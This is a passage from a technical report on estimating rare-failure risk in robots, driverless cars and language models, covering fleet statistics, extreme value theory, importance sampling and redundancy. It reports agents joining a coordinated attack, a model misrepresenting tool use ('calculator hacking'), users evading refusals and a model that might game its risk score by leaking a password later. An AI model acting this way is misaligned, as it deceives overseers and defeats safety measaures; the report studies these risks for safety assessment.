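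In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron mode. Part of the software did not register a correction made during the roughly eight seconds when the machine was setting its magnets. The machine could then fire a beam of the strength needed for X-rays without the metal target that normally stood in its path.

After these accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there had often blown fuses by entering settings in unusual orders. The fuses had protected patients from the software, and nobody had counted the blown fuses as software failures.

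The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over about two years before its first overdose. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with an overdose risk of up to 0.6 per cent per patient. The second overdose came three weeks after the first. One likely reason for the long quiet period is that the fault occurred only when an operator finished a correction within eight seconds, and operators became faster with practice. The risk could therefore rise even though the build stayed the same.

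### What a thousand copies can show

Keeping the build fixed removes the restart problem but leaves open how to count copies. Suppose 1,000 robots with the same build run day and night for 30 days without a serious injury. That is 720,000 robot-hours, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per robot-hour.

When a hazard depends on each robot's own surroundings, every robot's hours count in full toward the fleet total, even if all the robots run identical software. For example, if a fault shows up only when a person bends down behind a pallet, a thousand robots in a thousand warehouses will meet that situation about a thousand times as often as one robot.

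The robots' hours can't be added together when a cause reaches every robot at once. An expired security certificate, a wrong map on a shared server or a date that the software can't handle would affect all thousand robots in the same minute. The fleet has had only 720 hours in which such a trigger could have occurred.

| Cause of the hazard | Exposure in 30 days | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's surroundings | 720,000 robot-hours | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour |
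| Something shared by a site, with 50 sites | 36,000 site-hours | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per site-hour |
| Something shared by the whole fleet | 720 hours | 4.2 × 10⁻³ per hour |

The last bound allows up to 36 fleet-wide triggers a year. Adding another 9,000 robots would not lower it, and would put ten times as many people at risk from each trigger. Only a longer period without a trigger would lower it, and bounding the rate at one per decade would take 30 years. Software that changes every two weeks will never build up a 30-year record, so engineers have to look for shared triggers directly, for instance by moving clocks forward or cutting network connections on a test fleet.

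Some faults shared by every copy appear only after a long uninterrupted run. In 2015, the FAA warned that the generator control units on the Boeing 787 would shut down after 248 days of continuous power because a software counter would overflow. If an aircraft's four main units had started together, they could all shut down at once and cut off all AC power, even in flight. A thousand aircraft whose crews restarted the units every month could have flown for decades without revealing this fault, because no unit would have run long enough to trigger it.

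### When more clean tests lower confidence

An assessor may suspect that test results are linked but not know how. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that suspicion in the calculation instead of assuming independence. They later extended the method to test records that include failures.

The model's two unknowns are x, the overall chance that a run fails, and λ, the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. Runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every run has the same result as the first, so the system has the same chance, 1 − x, of passing a million tests as of passing one.

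Suppose an assessor is 75 per cent sure that a system fails on at most one run in 100,000, and wants to claim a limit of one in 10,000. The assessor also sees a 1 per cent chance that results are linked in this extreme way. Placing all the doubt as unfavourably as possible gives these figures:

| Clean runs | Confidence that the limit holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
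| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, clean runs rule out systems that exceed the limit and fail independently. But a system that fails independently once in 100,000 runs should fail about ten times in a million, so a million clean runs would be very unlikely. The explanation that the runs' results are linked then becomes more probable, even though it started at 1 per cent. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary causes of such linked results: the tests may be easier than real use, or the software that checks the results may be missing failures.

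The fall does not occur if the system might have no faults, since a faultless system would also pass a million tests. With 75 per cent confidence that the system is faultless, the figure in this example would level off at about 99 per cent. A few isolated failures can also help, because they show that the results are not completely dependent on one another and that the test can detect a failure. A learned policy with a small but real failure rate should therefore have some failures in a long enough record, and a developer who reports none should check the logging before relying on that record.

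The model describes successive runs of one system, not copies running side by side. But the copies' results can be linked in the same way if they all work in the same easy conditions or report through the same faulty logger. A larger fleet would then record more failure-free hours without strengthening the evidence that the hazard is rare.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents had joined the same attack. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own.

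If each agent had decided independently with a 10 per cent chance of joining, about 120 would have taken part, and the number would almost never have exceeded 160. So either most copies were likely to join in that situation, or some joined because others had. The second is possible for agents that can exchange messages, which most robots can't do.

For counting exposure, the attack was one event with 700 participants. Suppose 1,200 such agents had first worked for a week without incident. Pooling their 201,600 agent-hours would suggest an average of at most 0.43 attackers over the next day. But if the danger comes from a situation all the agents share, the record is only 168 hours long, and the upper limit becomes an average of 0.43 attacks over the next day, each of which could involve hundreds of agents.

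## Whether minor events and simulation can predict rare severe ones

A robot fleet that changes builds every fortnight never collects enough hours on any one build to support a strict target. Some developers therefore measure more frequent events and use them to estimate the rate of serious harm. They may count minor crashes and near misses, measure how close each encounter came to a collision, or simulate accidents. These methods all need fewer hours because they assume a relationship between the frequent events and the severe ones.

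### Near misses and minor crashes

The simplest assumption is a constant ratio. If a fraction r of minor events turn out to be severe, then

severe rate = minor rate × r

If one in every 300 contacts between a robot and a person causes a serious injury, a target of one serious injury per million hours allows 300 contacts per million hours. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours without any contact would be enough to support that contact rate. A hundred warehouse robots run that many hours in about a week, while testing the injury rate directly would take them five years without a serious injury.

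But as with a protective layer's failure probability, measuring r from fleet data is no faster than measuring the rate of serious injuries directly, because the roughly 900 contacts needed would take 3 million hours to accumulate. The ratio therefore has to be estimated from other evidence, such as data from similar machines or the physics of impacts. If the true ratio is 1 in 30, the upper bound on serious injuries is ten times too low.

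The best-known ratio is from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with major injuries at the top, and many concluded that preventing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

Heinrich's ratio was for similar accidents, and that version is easier to defend. A robot arm that often bumps people lightly will probably hit someone hard eventually. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check the records behind the numbers, and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Preventing slips and cuts doesn't prevent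 that kind of failure, but the panel that investigated BP's refineries, led by James Baker, found that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

Driverless cars provide a newer test of whether the ratio is constant. If it were, they would reduce minor and severe crashes by the same percentage, but Waymo's cars have had 82 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than expected from human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. Among those expected crashes, about 1 injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. If the ratio held, chance would produce a count that low less than 1 per cent of the time.

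An earlier edition of Waymo's figures has a similar gap, with reductions of 82 and 92 per cent. Within a single city, though, one reduction predicted the other poorly. Injury crashes were 90 per cent lower in San Francisco and only 64 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but of the two, only Los Angeles had no serious crashes, although the counts were small.

Heinrich's own ratio, one major injury for every 300 harmless accidents, gives a worse prediction. Waymo had 20 contacts and no reported injuries in its first million driverless miles. At that rate, the ratio implies about 18 serious crashes over the fleet's 271.3 million miles, six times the actual number.

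Both predictions were too high, which is the safer error, but predictions of deaths may be too low. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were probably fatal, compared with roughly one in 12 to one in 20 for human drivers. If Waymo's serious crashes were no deadlier than human drivers', at least two of three would be fatal at most about 2 per cent of the time. Three crashes are too few to settle whether Waymo's are deadlier, but that would make sense if the cars avoid most ordinary crashes and are left with the ones that other people cause at high speed. The large fall in serious crashes is therefore weak evidence about how far deaths have fallen.

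Near misses are much stronger evidence of danger than their absence is of safety, because some failures give no warning. Waymo's cars hit no children when they passed stopped school buses, but the violations revealed a fault that could kill a child. By contrast, the counter in the Boeing 787's generator controls would have caused no minor trouble in the 247 days before it overflowed.

### Extrapolating from close encounters

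A count of near misses leaves out how near each one was. *Time to collision* is the time left before two objects would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. A fleet can record it at every encounter, and a collision is an encounter in which it reaches zero. *Extreme value theory* can extrapolate from the closest encounters to the chance of a collision. Engineers also use it to estimate the height of rare floods.

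The analyst chooses a threshold, such as one second, and keeps only the encounters that fall below it. The excess y is how far below the threshold an encounter went. For a wide range of measurements, if the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses approximately follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution:

chance of an excess greater than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger excesses become less likely. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no encounter can pass a certain limit. If ξ is positive, very close encounters are more common than under the exponential formula.

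Suppose a fleet runs for 10,000 hours and records 1,000 encounters in which the time to collision with a person falls below one second. The excess, meaning how far the time falls below one second, averages 0.1 seconds, and contact is an excess of one second. Every row of the table matches that average excess.

| Shape ξ | Expected encounters under half a second | Predicted contacts per million hours |
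|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 2 | 0.000004 |
| −0.05 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 57 |

The fleet can observe the difference between these curves almost only in the middle column, and a count of seven there could easily have come from any of the middle three rows. With 1,000 encounters, the 95 per cent margin of error on the shape is about 0.06 either way, so a shape estimate of zero is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 27 contacts per million hours. Halving the margin requires four times as many encounters.

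Even so, the method is more informative than the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 300 contacts per million hours after 10,000 hours without contact. The improvement depends on the curve keeping the same shape up to the point of contact, but the curve describes encounters in which the robot detected the person and reacted more or less normally. If the brake controller crashes, the robot can go from a comfortable distance to contact without any earlier close encounters. If the robot's own sensors measure the time to collision, they record nothing for a person they fail to detect.

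### Forecasting rare answers from language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to a similar problem. Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day. A model that never gives dangerous instructions in testing could still give them after release.

A single answer is either harmful or not. But if the same query is repeated many times, a certain fraction of the answers will be harmful, even if that fraction is tiny. Jones and colleagues call this the query's *elicitation probability*, p, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query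 in n exceeds is then

−(ln n + b)/a

Using the straight line is equivalent to assuming that ξ is zero. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Extending the line gives about 3 per cent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 18 per cent for the worst of 100,000, so a developer could forecast a serious problem before seeing a single harmful answer.

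For their main test, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders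 of magnitude and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

They also ran a smaller test, closer to real use, in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 per cent of cases.

These tests drew the small and large samples from the same pool of queries, and the large sample was at most 1,000 times the size of the small one. Real users change what they ask, and some adapt their requests to get around a model's refusals. Jones and colleagues left the study of such changes to later work.

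In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts from real users that a public dataset had marked as toxic. For each model, they forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that its reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts, only about eight times as many.

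They trace the errors to three sources. The first is random variation in the top few scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. The second is a mismatch between the true tail and the line. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line assumes, and too high if it is lighter. The third is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. The line then describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. A more flexible curve can help with the second problem but not the third, because the test contains no information about the missing kind. Jones and colleagues may have had fewer underestimates because their test was less likely to miss a kind of prompt. A model following a single instruction wrote all their queries about each substance, while real users send many different kinds of prompt.

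Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning the model so that the line fitted to a small sample predicts the worst case in a large one. In a game where the model had to protect a password, fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords it had not trained on. Attack prompts made up 0.32 per cent of the total, so a sample of 44 usually contained none. A gentler version reduced the squared error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The method still needs examples of the rare kind during training, so it can't prepare a forecast for an attack nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer.

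### Running the dangerous cases more often

Engineers can simulate rare situations directly, much as they can create demands for a protective layer on a test rig. Suppose a person steps out from behind a pallet within a metre of a warehouse robot in one encounter out of 10,000, and the robot hits the person in one out of 100 of those cases. If all other encounters are harmless, the collision rate is one per million encounters. If engineers simulated encounters at their natural frequency, they would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 collisions, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent.

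*Importance sampling* runs the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for it. If case x has frequency f(x) in real use and g(x) in the simulation, each run counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x). After N runs, the estimated rate of harm is

(1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the run ended in harm and 0 if it didn't. If the tester simulates only people stepping out from behind pallets, 10,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is again one per million, from a ten-thousandth of the runs.

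The weights correct for the tester's choice of cases, but they can't correct a wrong value of f or h. If people really step out once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate is five times too low. If the simulated floor is always dry and the real robot hits people three times in 100, the estimate is three times too low. Together, these errors make the true rate 15 times the estimate. The calculated margin of error is still 20 per cent, and more runs would shrink it without correcting the estimate.

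The assumption that all other encounters are harmless is also hard to check. If the tester adds 5,000 ordinary encounters and sees no collisions, the upper bound on their collision rate is 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times the estimate for the whole system. Using fewer runs therefore depends on already knowing which encounters are dangerous. The estimate also leaves out any failure that nobody put into the simulation or that its physics can't produce.

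For a language model, part of the correction can be exact. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. Its method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and reweights the results. The weights come from the probabilities that both versions assign to each answer, so they don't require field data. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers. But the result applies to one query, and a developer still has to know how often users send queries like it.

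In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompts as well. They begin with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that one prompt in 1,000 would cause. They used this method to study excessively long and repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially when they changed the rule. They say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in use.

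### Comparing a simulation with what happened

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and compared these rates with the rates after the new model's release. They also measured how much of the error in their predictions came from the simulator and how much from the mix of cases.

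Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that assumption for eight of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

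The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they simulated GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from its own deployment. This removed differences in what users asked, but most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Outdated conversations therefore mattered less than differences between the simulated and real systems. OpenAI thinks it can partly fix those differences.

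All of these misbehaviours were common enough to count. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but accept that this could still miss dangers from a new model's new abilities.

### Zoox's case for its robotaxis

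Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, published a safety framework in August 2026 that depends mainly on analysis. Its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so a human driver can't supervise them on public roads. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) quotes Zoox vice president Qi Hommes as saying the company had to rely on simulation and data "rather than just driving a lot of miles".

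Zoox's main measure, called CIF, is the predicted number of miles per collision, per injury and per death. Engineers estimate and add up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle hardware and fleet operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Zoox requires the total to meet its target before it releases any software or changes the hardware or procedures in a way that could affect safety. It bases the target on crash rates for human drivers, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use.

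To test its driving software, Zoox searches simulated scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, tests variations of them, and weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such conditions. It also replays recorded drives with the latest software, stages some situations on a closed course, and drives each new version in ordinary cars with a human supervisor. Zoox acknowledges that weighting by frequency isn't enough for rare emergencies, so it also tests a separate set of them, in which the simulated robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

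Outsiders can examine Zoox's method but not its result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't define how much safer than human drivers its vehicles must be, or publish the figure they currently achieve. Axios notes that the framework is not an independent certification.

Hommes says 3 million miles of driving now give Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance is enough for a reasonable check on the predicted injury rate. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 3 million miles would produce about 11 crashes with a reported injury, but only about 0.03 deaths. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on Zoox's death rate would be one per million miles, about 90 times the human rate. The prediction for deaths still depends on the simulations and on assumptions about how often a crash is fatal.

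Five weeks before Axios reported on the framework, Zoox notified NHTSA of a recall covering 105 robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox met heavy smoke on 20 June that hid an active fire scene with no traffic cones around it. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox updated the software by 15 July. NHTSA had recently called on driverless-car companies to improve how their vehicles respond to emergencies, according to Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

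Zoox told the regulator that it had never had another such event. It also described the update as improving an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had not overlooked smoke altogether. The faulty software had been on public roads since 23 April. If Zoox was already using the approval process it later published, that software had passed it.

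## Whether a protective layer fails separately from the learned policy, and what it cannot cover

Simulations and near misses reveal little about a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for. A protective layer can guard against such failures because it can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it. But the layer must be working when the learned policy fails, and it must be able to detect the danger. Its failure rate on a test rig does not account for cases where one cause disables both the layer and the policy, or where the layer's sensors cannot detect the hazard.

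### A hundred years without a coincidence

Butler and Finelli accept that computers in separate boxes, with separate power supplies, break down more or less independently. They don't accept this for programs written by separate teams, because programming errors come from human reasoning and different teams can make the same mistake.

In their example, each version of a program has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in any given hour. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together in that hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the true chance is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing (876,000 hours) would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no coincident failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and claim a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, although by the rule of three their data support only an upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

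A lot can depend on whether failures are assumed to be independent. Butler and Finelli also consider three software versions that vote on an answer once a second, each wrong on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Experiments can reveal linked failures if they coincide often enough to observe, but no feasible experiment can rule out a link between very rare failures.

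### Twenty-seven programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports the best-known experiment on this question. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

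Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99 per cent confidence, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

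This average excess is a poor guide to any particular pair, and some pairs were much worse. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others, so the Californian program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginian one. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Another pair failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected under independence.

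About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which would make certain inputs hard for every version. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

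Burns and Littlewood note that even in this experiment, voting among three versions helped considerably on average. The experiment is therefore evidence against multiplying the versions' failure rates, but not against having a backup. Cost also used to discourage writing several versions, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program because language models make them cheap to write. The lower cost doesn't make the versions independent, especially if one model writes them all and misreads the specification the same way each time.

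A learned policy and a protective layer usually have less in common than 27 programs written to one specification have with each other. The layer has a simpler job and often uses a different method, so its designers may well avoid the policy's mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby's theorem also doesn't require the two to fail independently, because it uses the probability that the layer is perfect. But nobody can claim that a sensor detects people perfectly, and sensor errors are the most likely reason for the two to fail together.

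### Cameras in one system, radar and lidar in the other

Mobileye's driverless cars use two separate sensing subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Mobileye says this separation makes the subsystems more independent, so that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's probability of missing it. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

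Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this with the usual approach, in which all sensors contribute to a single model of the car's surroundings. The company runs a separate development fleet for each subsystem and says it can validate each subsystem, and each later update, with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the arithmetic behind such a saving. Its target is one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million failure-free hours to demonstrate at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a subsystem fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 failure-free hours. If two such subsystems fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, one-tenth of the target rate.

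The paper calls a direct test infeasible even for the largest fleet, because it multiplies 10 million hours by 30 miles per hour and gets 30 billion miles. The correct product is 300 million miles, and Waymo's fleet has driven nearly that far, although with many software builds.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's paper on its safe-distance rules, requires only approximate independence. In the example above, the car would still meet its target if failures coincided ten times as often as independence predicts, which means up to one camera failure in 1,000 could coincide with a radar-lidar failure.

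To demonstrate that limit at 95 per cent confidence, however, a tester would need to see 3,000 camera failures without one coincidence. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, the same as testing the whole car. Mobileye also tests its camera software on recordings from billions of miles of customers' driving. Those recordings could supply many camera failures, but they would reveal coincidences only if the cars also carried the second subsystem.

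Ordinary detection errors provide some evidence. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each found. The next table compares how often both detectors missed an object with the product of their individual miss rates.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
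|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The excess appears at every distance, so it can't be due only to distant objects being harder for both sensors. It is proportionally largest within 10 metres, where a miss leaves the least time to react. These are research detectors working without radar, and an object counts as missed if they place it too inaccurately. A car that tracks objects over many frames would miss far fewer, so the table is weak evidence of the absolute miss rates of Mobileye's system.

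The excess could be much larger for rare failures. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10,000, a shared cause that occurs once in a million hours would make coincident failures about 100 times as common as independence predicts. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light, one shared cause, can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, which significantly increased safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software delays that affect data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that misplace objects while every sensor appears healthy.

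Mobileye's split helps with some shared weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty separating it from the background. Mobileye puts radar and lidar in one subsystem and cameras in another, so the cameras may still detect the object. The framework concludes that using different sensor principles can often minimise such common factors but not eliminate them.

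Training networks to disagree has not solved the problem either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes preliminary experiments with groups of up to five networks on simple image-classification tasks. Special training could reduce the average correlation between their errors to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse, and the groups performed far worse than groups of independent networks would.

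Mobileye no longer treats a long average time between failures as sufficient. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) still call it critical and also require developers to eliminate unreasonable risks. The added requirement is sensible, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about coincident failures.

### When an update changes the demands

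Unlike a learned policy that changes every fortnight, a protective layer can build up a single record across policy updates, as long as engineers leave the layer's hardware and software alone. Evidence about how quickly it brakes, or how often its scanner detects an upright person at 2 metres, still applies after someone retrains the policy.

But a new policy can change the mix of demands, which can change the layer's overall probability of failure. Suppose a layer fails on one in a million easy demands, such as a person standing in clear view, and one in 10,000 hard demands, such as a person kneeling behind a pallet. The next table shows an update that removes most of the easy demands but makes the hard ones more common.

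| Per billion robot-hours | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Easy demands | 990,000 | 90,000 |
| Hard demands | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| All demands | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Failures of the layer | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The policy now makes 88 per cent fewer dangerous mistakes, yet the layer lets through about 50 per cent more. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used a simulated car to show how training could cause this kind of regression. The risk is greater if developers train the policy with the layer switched on and penalise only collisions, because training then rarely penalises the policy for entering situations that the layer usually handles.

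The old record is still useful if the maker has sorted it by type of demand. Suppose the layer had handled 300,000 demands in the original mix without a failure. The pooling formula for a new mix of conditions gives an upper bound of 10 failures per billion hours before the update and 30 after it, because hard demands are now three times as common. To restore the original bound, the maker needs 6,000 more failure-free hard demands and no additional easy ones. But the maker must first notice that the mix has changed, and a few weeks of operation may contain very few hard demands.

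### Robots that cannot simply stop

Cutting a two-legged robot's power can make it fall. If a 1.5-metre robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.6 metres per second, the speed of an object dropped from more than 2 metres. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure a child beside it.

To stop safely, the robot has to step, crouch or sit down under control. It also has to begin early enough, since a robot can still be upright when it is already too late to prevent a fall. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, train a neural network to recognise this point. Their danger signal, ℓ, is above zero when the robot is falling or colliding. The network estimates the highest value that ℓ will reach from the robot's present state x onwards:

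V(x) = max(ℓ(x), V(next state))

If V is above zero, the robot is heading for a fall or collision even if nothing looks wrong yet. The researchers tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, in simulation and on real hardware. The method predicted the boundary between safe and unsafe states better than earlier methods that learn by looking one step ahead.

A conventional calculation would divide the states into a grid and check each cell. The robot in their model has 37 degrees of freedom, so even ten values for each would give 10³⁷ combinations, before counting speeds. This is a strong reason to use learning, but learning makes the layer less separate from the policy, because V describes what will happen under one particular policy. A new policy may need a new V, and the layer's record would then restart along with the policy's. Chen and colleagues also note that a network trained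 on sampled states needs further verification before anyone can guarantee safety.

Designers can also give the robot a wheeled base that stays upright without power, make it lighter, or keep people far enough away that it can't fall on them. A simpler balance controller might handle the crouch without the learned policy. These measures make safety depend less on the learned weights, but a legged robot working next to people can't rely on a power cut alone.

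### Harm from permitted actions

Limits on force and speed apply while the robot moves, but harm can come later. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) give an example in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*. A humanoid in a kindergarten puts a can on a table, 2 centimetres from the edge, and the can falls when a child runs past and bumps the table. This could happen even if the robot moved gently and kept its distance from everyone.

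One proposed rule is that the robot must place objects at least 10 centimetres from a table's edge. A simple program can enforce the distance, but applying the rule also requires recognising the table, finding its edge and locating the object. The right rule also depends on where the robot is, because a can near the edge matters much less in an empty storeroom. The example comes from a company and isn't backed by experiments, but the problem is real for any robot that handles hot drinks, tools or medicines.

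Learned perception can also be poor at these judgements. Odinokov and Yavorskiy describe ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark based partly on real injury reports. When models had to combine a robot's physical limits with physics and images, every model tested violated at least 30 per cent of the constraints. Further training on reasoning about safety improved the results considerably. These results support the case for better learned judgement, but they do not show that a policy can already be trusted with the task.

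Formal driving rules leave a similar gap. Mobileye's 2017 paper considers a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it may keep driving at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the rules don't hold the car responsible. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't require the car to slow down for a small child watching a ball roll into the road, as a careful driver would. The learned policy would have to recognise the need to slow down.

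A group of machines can also cause problems even when each one works as designed. Odinokov and Yavorskiy mention warehouse robots that block one another and delivery robots that change how pedestrians move along a street. A layer that checks one robot's distance from the nearest person cannot detect either problem.

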